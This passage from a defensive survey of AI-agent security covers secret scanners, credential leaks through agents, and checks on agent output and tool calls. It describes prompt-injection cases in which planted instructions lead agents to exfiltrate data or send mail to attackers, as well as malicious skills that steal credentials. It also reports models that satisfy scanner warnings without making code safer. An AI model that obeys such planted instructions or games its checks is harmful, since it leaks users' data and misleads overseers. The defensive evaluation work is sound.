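Gitleaks had a separate defect. Its rules for six of the nine credential types it detected, including AWS keys, accepted only certain characters immediately after the credential. In one common coding situation, Gitleaks missed every credential of those six types, and its overall detection rate fell to 33%. Mishra confirmed the cause in Gitleaks' public configuration. The test used version 8.21.2, from 2024, so operators should test the version they have. Moving old Gitleaks rules to Betterleaks could also transfer the defect.

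Surrounding characters did not affect TruffleHog's detection, but it depended heavily on companion credentials. With live verification turned off, TruffleHog detected 67% of credentials that appeared alone, 83% when their companions were present, and 100% when a file contained several credentials. In a realistic settings file, it detected 83%. It found none of the AWS key IDs when they appeared alone, but all of them when the secret key was also present.

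### Why the test produced no ranking

Mishra also compared the three scanners on 400 credentials of ten types. Mishra's own scanner, GitHub Autopilot, found all of them. Gitleaks found 80% or 90%, depending on how realistic the credentials were, and TruffleHog found 60%. Mishra doesn't claim that GitHub Autopilot is better, even though it found the most credentials in this test.

Each scanner found either all 40 samples of a credential type or none of them, so the comparison effectively has only ten observations, one per type. In the largest difference between two scanners, GitHub Autopilot found four types that TruffleHog missed and missed none that TruffleHog found. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). Stronger evidence would require testing more credential types rather than more samples of each.

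The false-alarm results depended on the test material. On 700 harmless lines, some of them made to resemble credentials, GitHub Autopilot raised 17 false alarms, while Gitleaks and TruffleHog raised none. On the real code, GitHub Autopilot had the fewest findings per thousand lines, although all ten of its findings were false. Much of its advantage came from Mishra's own repository, where it has special rules for ignoring test data. In the three projects by other developers, it had 10 findings, Gitleaks had 12 and TruffleHog had 27.

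### A test on 194 credentials from running websites

An agent might read credentials that aren't in any code repository. For example, a build system can insert a key into a website's code just before publication. Gorijala examined about 2,000 web applications and other assets belonging to one organisation and found live credentials in the public content of 113 applications. A test of nine scanners on 194 of these credentials, published in September 2026, gave very different results from Mishra's.

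SecretSifter, a scanner designed for this kind of content, found 151 of the 194 (77.8%). TruffleHog came second with 71 (36.6%). Their precision was similar, at 86% and 90%. SecretFinder found 63 but also raised 1,402 false alarms, because minified code contains many hashes and identifiers that look like keys.

Gorijala built SecretSifter, assembled the reference set and designed the comparison, which creates a risk of bias. Three steps reduce that risk. Claude Opus 4.7 extracted candidate credentials from the websites' code without access to SecretSifter's rules or results, manual review added 27 credentials that Claude had missed, and GPT-5.5 then agreed with 207 of Claude's 247 original candidates.

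The mix of credentials strongly affected the result. Almost half (91 of 194) were either Azure API Management keys or blocks of encrypted settings stored next to their decryption keys. SecretSifter found all 91 and TruffleHog found none. TruffleHog found 71 (69%) of the other 103. An organisation that doesn't use Azure might therefore see a much smaller difference between the two tools.

Gorijala gave TruffleHog and three other scanners six extra rules to make the comparison fairer. Two of these rules were for the same Azure keys and encrypted blocks, so it is strange that TruffleHog still found none. Gorijala also described the TruffleHog version used, 3.83.7, as the latest release in May 2026, but Wang and colleagues had already used 3.86.1 in their 2025 paper on Argus.

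SecretSifter's totals don't add up either. Its results for the eight types of credential sum to 189 out of 194, which would mean it missed only five, but the headline figure implies it missed 43. Gorijala explains that some credentials have more than one type label, but the sizes of the eight groups add up to exactly 194, so none can have been counted twice. The results by type also conflict with the claim that no scanner found 27 of the credentials. SecretSifter did better than TruffleHog by either figure, but its exact detection rate is uncertain.

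### Learned detectors and Argus

A trained model can recognise some credentials that have no fixed format. In *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs*, Biringa and Kul (2025) used two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, to turn each string into a list of numbers. A small classifier then sorted the strings into eight types, such as passwords and private keys. On CredData, its F1 score was 13% higher than the previous best.

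The models take up about 1.3 GB and 6 GB, far more than a list of patterns, though an ordinary server can store either one. Biringa and Kul trained and tested their system on different parts of the same collection. As with the injection classifiers that Fomin tested, the system could perform worse on text from a new source, such as email.

Argus, from Wang and colleagues, uses a general language model to review what a pattern-based scanner finds. TruffleHog first supplies a list of candidates. Argus then examines each one in up to three stages:

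- It checks the string itself for placeholders and formatting errors.
- It reads the surrounding text to see whether the credential is only an example.
- It searches the rest of the project for code that uses the credential.

In a test on 97 repositories, slightly more than half of which contained a real leak, Argus classified 94.9% correctly, with 96.4% precision and 94.6% recall. The test cases came from TruffleHog's hits, so the recall figure doesn't count credentials that TruffleHog missed, and Argus can't recover those.

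The third stage accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy, which was 76.3% with only the first stage and 77.3% with the first two. This is a problem when using Argus on an agent's tool outputs, because the third stage searches the surrounding project and an email usually has none. Argus would probably be more useful for a coding agent than for an email assistant.

The whole test cost $2.21 and took 68 minutes, or about 42 seconds per repository. That is fine for an overnight scan but slow for a filter that an agent must wait for at every step. Asking GPT-4o a single direct question cost less than half a cent and took about six seconds per repository, but the answers were much less accurate.

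Argus also sends possible secrets to the company that hosts its language model. Wang and colleagues deactivated the real credentials in their test set before releasing it, so that no live ones were put at risk. An operator who wants this kind of review for working credentials could run a model on their own machine. Rice plans to add a similar option to Betterleaks, which would anonymise the data first and let users choose a local or remote model.

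## Where agents leak credentials and what to do with a hit

A secret scanner can prevent a leak only if it runs before the credential goes somewhere it shouldn't. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a program that downloads invoices from an accounting service has stopped working. The program logs in with the dummy key demo_7Qm2xV9kLr4T. The key might pass from a configuration file or an environment variable into the program's output, and from there into the model's context. It could then end up in a log, a commit or a message.

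### Configuration files and environment variables

Developers often write keys directly into the files that configure an agent's tools. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanning, found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). GitGuardian attributes this partly to popular setup guides, which often tell people to put the key in the file.

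Other keys get into these files by accident. Claude Code keeps a local settings file of the shell commands a user has approved, including any keys typed into them. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that the security company Lakera searched about 46,500 published packages and found this settings file in 428 of them. Thirty-three of those files contained live credentials.

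At this point a scanner can still prevent every later leak by finding the key before the agent opens the file or the developer publishes it. But the program needs the key, so the developer may move it to an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) warns that these variables hold secrets from many services in one place, and that reading them leaves no record of file access. A file scanner won't find the key there. If the agent runs a command that lists all the variables, the command's text won't contain the key either, so a scanner can first find it in the output.

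### Program output

Keys can appear in output that no one expected to contain them. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a command that listed the programs running on a machine. One program had been started with an Azure OpenAI key in its command line, so the list included the key.

Debug messages are a more common cause. The invoice program might print all its settings, including the key, whenever a login fails. That does little harm on the developer's own screen, but when an agent runs the program, the key goes into the model's prompt.

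*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often credentials leak through skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that give an agent a new ability. The study sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the SkillsMP marketplace. Keyword searches and code analysis narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates, such as skills whose code passed a credential to a function that prints or sends data.

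They then ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated container that held fake credentials. Each credential had a unique marker, so they could trace any leak to a particular skill. Every skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on content with planted instructions. Three reviewers examined the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously and compared each one's behavior with its documentation.

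The reviewers confirmed 520 affected skills, or 3.1% of the sample. They judged 83 to be malicious and 437 careless. The careless skills had 1,371 issues, of which 1,007 (73.5%) came from printed output, mainly debug messages that developers had forgotten to remove. Those 1,007 issues were 59% of the 1,708 found across both groups.

The study probably missed some leaks, because its code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and couldn't follow a key copied into another variable. Some of its results are also hard to reconcile. Chen and colleagues report that 466 of the 520 skills leaked during normal execution, but describe 237 of the 520 as behaving normally until attacked with the planted instructions.

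### Why a scanner may need to read the description

In 397 of the 520 skills (76.3%), the leak depended on the written instructions and the code together. One malicious skill offered to fetch weather forecasts, but its code read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an outside address. Many legitimate skills also read a credential and send it out to log in to a service. Comparing the weather skill's code with its description reveals the theft, because fetching a forecast doesn't require the user's credential file.

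A pattern scanner can't make this comparison. It would also find no key in the files of most affected skills, because the key was on the user's machine until the skill ran. Scanning skills before installation would mainly catch the 107 whose developers had written credentials into them.

A scanner that checks output at run time could miss fewer than 76.3% of the leaks, because it doesn't need to read a skill's description to recognise a user's key that the skill prints. Chen and colleagues recommend that harnesses remove recognisable credentials from program output before adding it to the model's context.

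### The model's context and logs

The harness resends the context at every step, so a scanner in a model gateway can still remove the key from later requests. It can't delete the copies that the model's host already has.

The agent may also reuse the key in a later task. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes agents that had read credentials earlier and, when asked to write down a database's host and API endpoint, also put the live credentials in the new file. A scanner can still catch the credentials when the agent tries to save the file.

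According to the same paper, the agent's gateway logs every tool call and its arguments to a file. A command containing the dummy key would therefore leave a copy of the key on disk. Some MCP servers make this worse by letting any user of the machine read their logs, according to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025). A scanner can redact log entries before the harness writes them, or search old logs for keys to delete.

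### Commits

Scanning is most established at the commit, when a developer saves a change to a code repository. A scanner that runs before the commit can keep a key out of the repository's history, but once the developer publishes the change, the scanner can only report the leak.

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Commits grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. The size of the increase depends on which count for 2024 is right. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier GitGuardian figure of 23.8 million for that year, but a 34% rise implies about 21.4 million.

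Commits made with Claude Code leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in these figures, but it says the report doesn't identify AI coding tools as the root cause of leaks. It also warns against reading the gap as a failure of the tool, because developers still decide what to publish. People who use Claude Code may build more software that needs keys, or they may be newer to programming. More than half of the developers active on GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year.

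Chen and colleagues' study has a similar limitation. They found signs of AI assistance in about 72% of the cases with credentials written into the code, but they didn't compare those cases with other skills.

### Outgoing messages

An agent can also publish a key directly. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined public posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that 101 agents had posted 572 strings matching API key patterns. These were only pattern matches, so some may have been harmless.

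Asking a person to check each message isn't a reliable substitute for a scanner. In *IssueGuard*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to submit bug reports and told them to look for secrets. When checking by hand, 66% still submitted a secret they had overlooked. Their scanner, also called IssueGuard, checks the text before the user posts it. Its precision was 92% on their benchmark but only 51% on text from 178 real repositories, so about half of its warnings there were false alarms.

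### Block, redact, replace or use a broker

Suppose the agent opens the invoice program's settings file and then tries a test request to the accounting service. A scanner that finds the dummy key at either step can block the step, redact the key, or replace it with a placeholder that a local program later turns back into the key. A broker makes this unnecessary by keeping the real key outside the agent's environment from the start.

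| Response | What the model receives | What happens to the test request |
|---|---|---|
| Block | An error saying that the file contains a key | The agent has no key to send, but it may be able to run the program, which reads the file itself |
| Redact | [REDACTED] | The agent may send this marker as the key, and the service refuses it |
| Replace and restore | demo_3Hc8pW5nZs6J | A local program puts the real key into the command, and the service accepts it |
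| Broker | A placeholder, which is all the file contains | A proxy adds the real key after the request leaves the agent's environment, and the service accepts it |

Blocking works well if the agent doesn't need the file. Redaction lets the agent read the other settings, one of which may be causing the fault. But if the agent rewrites the whole file, it could replace the real key with the redaction marker. And if the fault is in the key itself, such as a missing character, the agent can't find it under any of the four responses.

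Xia and Park built SlotGuard to replace and restore values automatically. It swaps each recognised key for a random string in the same format, remembers the match, and restores the real key only when a local tool needs it. They compared it with two simpler methods on 200 synthetic tasks, using four models:

| Method | Tasks completed, range across four models |
|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 93.5–100% |
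| SlotGuard | 89.5–100% |
| Placeholders labelled by type | 20.5–38.5% |
| Generic redaction | 2.5% |

The redaction result probably overstates the harm of hiding only keys, because the methods also hid private file paths, and an agent often can't continue without a usable path. SlotGuard keeps the file extension and part of the path, so the agent can still tell what kind of file it has.

In a separate test with 852 planted credentials, SlotGuard leaked none, while simpler replacement methods leaked 23.5% because some credentials were split up or embedded in other text. However, a key that SlotGuard doesn't recognise still goes to the model unchanged.

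Restoring a key can also be dangerous. If a planted instruction makes the agent send the placeholder to an attacker, a program that checks only the placeholder could swap in the real key on the way out. The program therefore has to check the destination too.

### What a broker can and can't protect

Brokers usually have this check built in. Docker's product for running agents in isolation gives the agent only a placeholder for the key, according to Docker's *Manage credentials*. A proxy on the user's computer adds the real key to encrypted web requests, but only for approved domains. fnox, an open-source tool, can also restrict the type of request and the part of the site it goes to. Some client software rejects a key in the wrong format, so Varlock lets the developer choose a placeholder that looks valid.

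Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends this kind of proxy. Anthropic also uses one for the Claude Code sessions it hosts. The agent has a limited credential, which the proxy exchanges for the user's GitHub token.

A service may repeat the key in its reply, for example in an error message. For credentials that users define themselves, Docker's proxy searches the reply for the key and several encoded forms of it, and masks any match. Docker warns that this can fail if the service splits the key across separate fields.

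Kenney and colleagues tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI. An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded, and their checks found no key in the agent's environment variables, the usual credential files or requests to other sites. All 16 security checks passed, but a connection to another service failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request.

A broker can't make an overly powerful key safe. If the dummy key can be used to delete invoices, a planted instruction could make the agent delete them, even though the agent never sees the real key. Kenney and colleagues scored this risk at 20 out of 25 without a broker and 15 with one, based on their own judgement. The developer should therefore give the invoice program a key that can only read invoices.

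*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) still lists brokers as an open research direction and notes a lack of benchmarks for leaks under realistic conditions. Even so, a broker is the best choice for a key that the agent needs for web requests, because the key never has to enter the prompt. A broker can't protect credentials that no one has registered with it, such as a bank password in an email, so operators still need a scanner for those.

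### Scanning hooks for coding agents

ggshield, GitGuardian's command-line scanner, has worked with coding agents' hooks since April 2026. It scans the user's prompt, then each tool call before it runs, and finally the tool's output. It can scan a file before the agent reads it, but a shell command has no output to scan until it has run. What ggshield can do about a key in that output depends on the agent, as GitGuardian's *Prevent leaks with AI Hooks* shows:

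| Coding agent | Key in a prompt | Key in a command or a file about to be read | Key in a tool's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Mistral Vibe | Blocks | Blocks | Withholds the output |
| Claude Code | Blocks | Blocks | Withholds output from shell commands and file reads, otherwise only notifies the user |
| Cursor, VS Code, Copilot CLI, Kiro CLI | Blocks | Blocks | Only notifies the user |
| Kiro IDE | Detects but doesn't block | Blocks | Only notifies the user |
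| Junie CLI | Blocks | Blocks | Doesn't scan |

If the invoice program prints the dummy key, ggshield can keep it from the model in Codex but not in Cursor. Codex still saves the original output in a local session file, which the user may want to delete.

ggshield sends the text it scans to GitGuardian's servers. If it can't complete a scan, the action runs by default, though GitGuardian's *Secret scanning for AI coding tools* explains how to make it block instead. A rival hook from Sonar fails closed. In Claude Code, however, Sonar scans prompts and checks files before the agent reads or writes them, so it would miss a key that appears only in a command's output.

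GitHub offers two kinds of protection through its MCP server. The first is a scanning tool that became generally available in May 2026 (GitHub, 2026). The agent runs it only when asked, usually to check code changes before a commit. The tool can't keep a key out of the context if the agent has already read the file containing it. GitHub doesn't save the findings as alerts, so they are available only in that session's chat.

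The second, push protection, automatically stops the server from including recognised secrets in commits, pull requests or files it creates for the agent. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) also began scanning the inputs of all tool calls to public repositories through its hosted server. By default, it blocks calls that contain a secret, but most users can override the block. Neither protection covers a key the agent sends by another route, such as email.

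### Revoking a leaked key

The operator should replace and revoke any key that has reached the model's host or the public. GitGuardian gives the same advice when ggshield could only notify the user. If ggshield withheld the output, the key never reached the model and doesn't need replacing.

Deleting a leaked key from a file or repository isn't enough, because other people may have copies. After developers removed credentials from the skills that Chen and colleagues had reported, they remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories. The operator should create a new key, switch the program over to it, cancel the old one and confirm that the old one no longer works. That last check would have shown Cline that its old npm token was still active.

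Many organisations never revoke their leaked keys. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. These figures cover only credentials it can test automatically, and it has no automatic test for 46% of the secrets it considers critical.

GitGuardian says teams leave old keys active because replacing them could break a running system. Giving each agent its own key reduces this risk. If the accounting service issues one key to the agent and another to the company's payment system, the developer can cancel the agent's key without interrupting payments.

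## Checking what the agent writes and does

An agent's output is either text for someone to read or a request to act, and the two need different checks. "Please find the invoice attached" is harmless as text, but an email containing it can do damage if sent to a stranger. A text check examines only the words, while an action check examines the tool call before the harness runs it, sometimes along with the user's request.

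### Schema validation

A schema is a formal description of what an output must contain. For a calendar tool, it might require a title and a date in a set format. The harness compares each output with the schema using ordinary code, so the check is fast and always gives the same result for the same output. The check works on tool calls and on any text that another program will read.

*ToolRLA* (2026) describes a simple check on tool names. Before sending a call, the harness looks up the name in its list of registered tools. If the tool doesn't exist, the agent gets an error listing the valid names and can try again. Calls to invented tools fell from about 8% to under 1%, but the developers also trained the model to recover from such errors, so the lookup doesn't account for the whole fall.

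In the test runs for *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), agents left a required value out of a tool call less than 0.2% of the time. The paper concentrates on an error that a schema can't catch, where the agent picks the right tool but fills in a plausible value that the user never gave. If the plumber's invoice has no due date, for example, the agent might choose one 30 days away, and the calendar entry would still pass the schema check.

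A schema is more useful for security when its fields accept only a narrow range of values. If the recipient of an email must be one of the user's saved contacts, an attacker can't supply a new address, as they could with a free-text field.

### Harmful content

Most harmful-content classifiers are guard models. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) defines these as auxiliary models that assess another model's inputs or outputs without changing that model. Meta's Llama Guard, a well-known open example, labels prompts and replies as safe or unsafe according to a list of categories. According to *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, Cloudflare chose Llama Guard 3 over keyword lists because they are easy to get around and ignore the context of a word.

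These classifiers protect people from what a model writes, but they are poor at recognising technical risks. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested nine of them on requests for insecure code, and four caught none. Llama Guard 4 caught 31% and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless requests. The smallest Llama Guard 3 caught 46% but flagged almost the same share of harmless requests, so it did no better than guessing.

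An operator who displays or stores a model's reasoning should check the reasoning as well as the final answer. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a model whose reasoning described ways to get a prohibited item past airport security, although its final answer was a refusal. A classifier that read only the final answer would have found nothing wrong.

### Personal data

Microsoft's Presidio is an open-source toolkit for finding and removing personal data. Its analyzer uses patterns to find data with a fixed format, such as card numbers, and can use a checksum to rule out some false matches. Names have no fixed format, so Presidio finds them with named-entity recognition, in which a trained language model labels the words that refer to people, places or organisations.

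Each match gets a score between 0 and 1, and nearby words can raise it. In "Maria's phone number is 212-555-0147", the named-entity model should find "Maria", and a pattern finds the number. The pattern alone gives a modest score because ten digits could be an order number, but the word "phone" raises it. The operator sets a minimum score, and a second component, the anonymizer, then replaces, masks, hashes or encrypts the matches that reach it.

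Presidio can't decide whether a disclosure is appropriate. A plumber's phone number is useful in the user's calendar but may not belong in a public post. Masking every phone number would remove it from the calendar too, so the policy should depend on where the text is going. Redacting credentials is easier in this respect because they rarely belong in any message.

### Links and images

The agent's final message can leak data if a planted instruction makes the agent put that data in the web address of an image or link. The user has to click a link, but many chat windows load an image as soon as they display the message.

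An attacker can also steal data through an agent's web tool. In an example from Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*, hidden text on a travel site tells an agent to summarise the user's chat history and include it in a web request. Limits on what the chat window displays wouldn't stop this, so the tool needs its own list of permitted destinations.

For messages, the safest limit is to load no remote images. If a product needs them, it can restrict them to approved sites, but an approved site that forwards requests or lets anyone collect data can defeat this limit. The product can also show a link's full address before opening it, although few users will notice data hidden in a long address.

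Developers should enforce these limits in the program that displays the message, because that program has to work out each web address before loading anything from it. A filter that searches the text for addresses must recognise every format the program accepts, and it may miss one.

### Streamed answers

Chat products usually stream an answer, displaying each word as the model produces it. This makes output checks harder, because a filter can't take back what someone has already read. For example, a pattern for 16-digit card numbers won't match until the last digit arrives, and by then the other 15 are already on the screen.

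The filter can avoid this by holding the answer until it is complete. If a model produces 50 tokens a second, the user waits 12 seconds for the first word of a 600-token answer. Holding blocks of 100 tokens instead cuts the wait to two seconds, and overlapping the blocks prevents a card number from being split between two checks. But a passage may be harmful only as a whole, and the user may have seen the first half before the filter flags the second.

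The right choice depends on who is reading. A user loses nothing by seeing part of their own phone number, but showing a bank's customer part of someone else's account details is a serious problem. The choice doesn't arise for tool calls, because the harness needs the complete arguments before it can run a call.

### Scanning generated code

A static scanner reads code without running it and looks for insecure patterns, such as a database query made by joining pieces of text. CodeShield is the scanner in LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source toolkit for protecting agents. It uses regular expressions and Semgrep rules. Semgrep is a scanner that can match the structure of code as well as its text.

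According to Meta, CodeShield's rules cover eight programming languages and more than 50 types of weakness. The first stage takes less than 100 milliseconds and settles about 90% of inputs. Anything suspicious goes to a fuller analysis, which takes about 300 milliseconds. If CodeShield finds a problem, it rejects the code, and the agent can revise it and try again.

Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports a precision of 96% and a recall of 79% for CodeShield's detector. The researchers labelled 50 pieces of model-written code per language by hand and compared their labels with the detector's. Meta had built the underlying test cases from insecure code that its detector found in open-source projects, so the cases are weighted towards weaknesses the detector has rules for.

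Later work suggests that CodeShield may perform less well on other code. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) scanned C and C++ programs written by ten models. CodeShield found three types of weakness, while the commercial scanner Snyk Code found ten. These counts don't show which findings were correct, but they suggest that CodeShield's coverage of C and C++ is narrow.

Other scanners also make many mistakes on generated code. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared Semgrep and CodeQL with human-checked labels for 1,080 samples. Semgrep classified 60% of the samples as secure, close to the true figure of 61%, but only 65% of its verdicts were correct. Random verdicts with the same proportions of secure and insecure would have been correct about 52% of the time. CodeQL classified 61% of the samples correctly, against 57% for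 random verdicts in its own proportions.

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, November 2026) tested Semgrep and another scanner, Bandit, on working Python programs written by three models. On one benchmark, most of the programs failed a security test, but the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of the insecure ones. On a second benchmark, chosen because scanners often flag its solutions, the scanners caught at least 80% of the insecure programs but also flagged so many secure ones that a flag was barely more informative than chance.

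Lunghi and colleagues also gave the models the scanners' warnings so they could fix the code. With the strongest model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, one method raised the share of programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4% on the second benchmark. Asking the model to criticise its own code, with no scanner, raised the share to 63.5% but used far more tokens. The two weaker models didn't improve significantly.

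A model can also avoid the scanner's warnings without making the code safer. On the second benchmark, the scanner-guided methods significantly increased the share of working programs with no warnings in all 12 comparisons. A language-model judge that assessed security separately found a significant improvement in only two of them. The judge agreed with each of two human experts on just under three-quarters of a sample, and the experts agreed with each other on 66%.

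Some warnings conflicted with the task. On a third benchmark, the specification required a network setting that Semgrep flags as unsafe. Despite an instruction in their prompt to put the task first, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which made the applications unreachable. An operator who uses CodeShield in a repair loop should therefore rerun the program's tests after each repair and let a person dismiss warnings that conflict with the task.

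### Fixed rules on tool calls

The simplest check on an agent's actions compares each tool call's name and arguments with a list of rules. An operator might let a coding agent read files in its project folder, forbid it from reading private keys, and require approval before it deletes anything.

*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes an open-source tool that applies such rules to an agent on the user's own computer. The tool intercepts each call and allows it, denies it or asks the user. It also records every decision so the user can later see what the agent tried to do. Decisions took 0.2 milliseconds on average.

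AgentWall passed 13 of 14 tests, all of which Aravind wrote. It failed on a command to delete a temporary folder. AgentWall should have asked the user, but a rule against deleting the entire disk matched the start of the command, so AgentWall denied it. Full paths on the test machine all begin with the same character, so the rule would block the agent from deleting any folder by its full path.

This was a cautious mistake, but it could make an agent useless for cleaning up files. Two of the other tests checked a limit on repeated calls and a change of policy during a session, which leaves only 12 that tested ordinary decisions. Twelve tests are enough to show that the program works as designed, but too few to estimate how often it would miss a dangerous action or interrupt a safe one.

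### Interpreting a command before judging it

Shell commands are harder to check with rules because the same command can be written in many ways. Variables, aliases and encoded characters can hide a dangerous instruction until the shell interprets them, so a rule that searches the original text may miss it.

AgentTrust, an open-source program, tries to reveal these instructions before checking a command. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes nine ways the program rewrites a command into a plainer form without running any of it. The program then checks the original and every rewritten version against 170 rules and uses the most severe result. The possible verdicts are allow, warn, block and human review. A full parser, which works out a command's complete structure, could handle more cases, but Yang avoided one partly because it is complex and partly because it might tempt developers to run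 embedded commands to see what they produce.

Yang built two test sets. For the first, Yang labeled 300 actions, such as file deletions and web requests. The table gives the results. An action counts as missed if it should have been blocked but the check allowed it or only gave a warning.

| Check | Correct verdicts | Safe actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
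| 50 simple patterns | 49.3% | 0% | 88.4% | 0.05 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge | 82.3% | 7.5% | 2.3% | 1,345 ms |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 95.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 1.72 ms |
| AgentTrust, rules and judge | 88.0% | 9.0% | 0.8% | 1,461 ms |

Adding the judge lowered overall accuracy because it flagged routine commands, such as copying files to a test server, but it also caught most of the dangerous actions that the rules missed. For an agent that can delete production data, catching those actions may well justify the extra interruptions.

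The second set has 630 actions, including about 95 that disguise a command. Without rewriting, AgentTrust missed 15.7% of the dangerous actions in this set, up from 6.4%. Yang reports overall accuracy as 96.7% in one place and 95.4% in another. Both figures are optimistic, because Yang added rules after finding actions that AgentTrust had missed and then tested it on the same actions.

AgentTrust also looks for dangerous sequences of actions, such as reading a sensitive file, encoding it and sending it out. Both test sets contained only single actions, so turning this feature off didn't change the accuracy on either, and its value is still unknown.

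In June 2026, Yang published a second *AgentTrust* paper with a much harder test, whose labels another person had checked. The rules alone got 48.1% of verdicts right, while four language-model judges got between 83.6% and 85.2%. Adding rules for cloud services raised the rules' accuracy to 56% but didn't help with threats involving databases or software packages.

This happens because a safe action and a harmful one can use the same command. A program might send usage statistics to a monitoring service or stolen data to an attacker, and the two actions differ in their contents and destination. Most of the attacks in this test were like this, so rules would probably do better on ordinary traffic. Even so, the result is a good reason not to rely on the first paper's 95% figure.

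### Comparing an action with the user's goal

A judge can consider why an agent is taking an action. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a user asking a cooking assistant for recipes. Searching a recipe collection serves that goal, but reading the user's medical records doesn't, even if the assistant has permission to do both.

AlignmentCheck, another part of LlamaFirewall, is a judge of this kind. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck*, it prompts a language model with the user's objective, the agent's reasoning and actions so far, and a few examples of how to judge them. If the model finds signs that the agent has started pursuing a different goal, LlamaFirewall stops the agent.

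With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge model, AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks in a private dataset, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI. At that rate, if each harmless task involved 20 independent checks, about 40% of those tasks would trigger at least one false alarm. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues called AlignmentCheck "still experimental" in *LlamaFirewall* (2025). It also needs the agent's reasoning, which some hosted models don't return in full.

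A judge may have to decide whether an instruction in a document is part of the task. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill has to take the account number from the bill. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) traces where each argument came from. Its judge allows a value from the ordinary contents of a document but blocks one from a passage that contains instructions. The system calls the judge only when simpler checks are inconclusive.

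### Mozilla.ai's test of two open judges

Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* tested whether two general-purpose judges, GLIDER and FlowJudge, could recognise faulty tool calls. Both are small open models trained to score text against written criteria. The test used 13,054 examples from HammerBench, a public benchmark. Each example contained a user's request, a list of available tools and a proposed call. The judges had to decide whether the tool existed, whether the call was relevant to the request, and whether it had enough parameters.

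GLIDER had an F1 score of 0.38. FlowJudge scored 0.09 without examples in its prompt and 0.5 with three. GLIDER couldn't use examples because it judged them instead of the call it was supposed to assess.

FlowJudge also gave different answers when Mozilla.ai repeated the test. Agreement between runs, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only about 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For one correct call, a lookup of a traffic violation, it gave the top score once and a lower score twice. Its explanation for one of the lower scores was contradictory, first stating that the call had all the necessary parameters and then that some were missing.

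Neither model was built to judge tool calls, as Mozilla.ai points out, so the results are weak evidence of how judges designed for the purpose would perform. Ordinary code can check two of the three criteria, whether a tool exists and whether a call has its required parameters, so a language model is needed only to assess relevance.

Newer judges trained or designed for agents do better, although their tests aren't comparable with Mozilla.ai's. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) presents DeAction, which checks agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its quick check caught 87% of off-task actions, but only 71% of its flags were correct. Adding a longer analysis of suspicious actions raised the share of correct flags to 85%, but lowered the share of off-task actions caught to 75%. The full process took 11.3 seconds on average, which is slow for an agent that may take dozens of steps.

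*ToolSafe* (2026) describes TS-Guard, a model trained to check tool calls before they run. On the paper's own benchmark, TS-Guard was much more accurate than AGrail, which uses an agent to work through a safety checklist. AGrail also took about eight times as long per check.

Operators should look for tests in which the judge had to decide before the action ran. *ScopeJudge* (2026) distinguishes such judges from those that read a completed record of the agent's work. A judge with the whole record can use an action's consequences as evidence, but a filter has only the earlier steps and the proposed call.

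### An email with an attachment

Suppose the user asks an agent to send the plumber's invoice to their accountant. The plumber's email again contains the planted request to send a copy to an outside address, and the input filter has missed it. The agent proposes an email to both addresses, with a short message and the invoice attached. The harness applies these checks before sending it:

| Check | Result | Reason |
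|---|---|---|
| Schema | Pass | The tool exists, both addresses are valid and the attachment is a PDF |
| Harmful-content classifier | Pass | The message is polite and harmless |
| Secret scanner | Pass | Neither the message nor the invoice contains a credential |
| Presidio | Pass | It finds the user's name and home address, which the operator's policy allows in invoices |
| Link and image limits | Pass | The message contains no links or images |
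| CodeShield | Not needed | The email contains no code |
| Fixed rules | Ask the user | An attachment would go to an address outside the user's contacts |
| Judge | Stop | The user asked to send the invoice only to the accountant, and the other address came from an instruction in the plumber's email |

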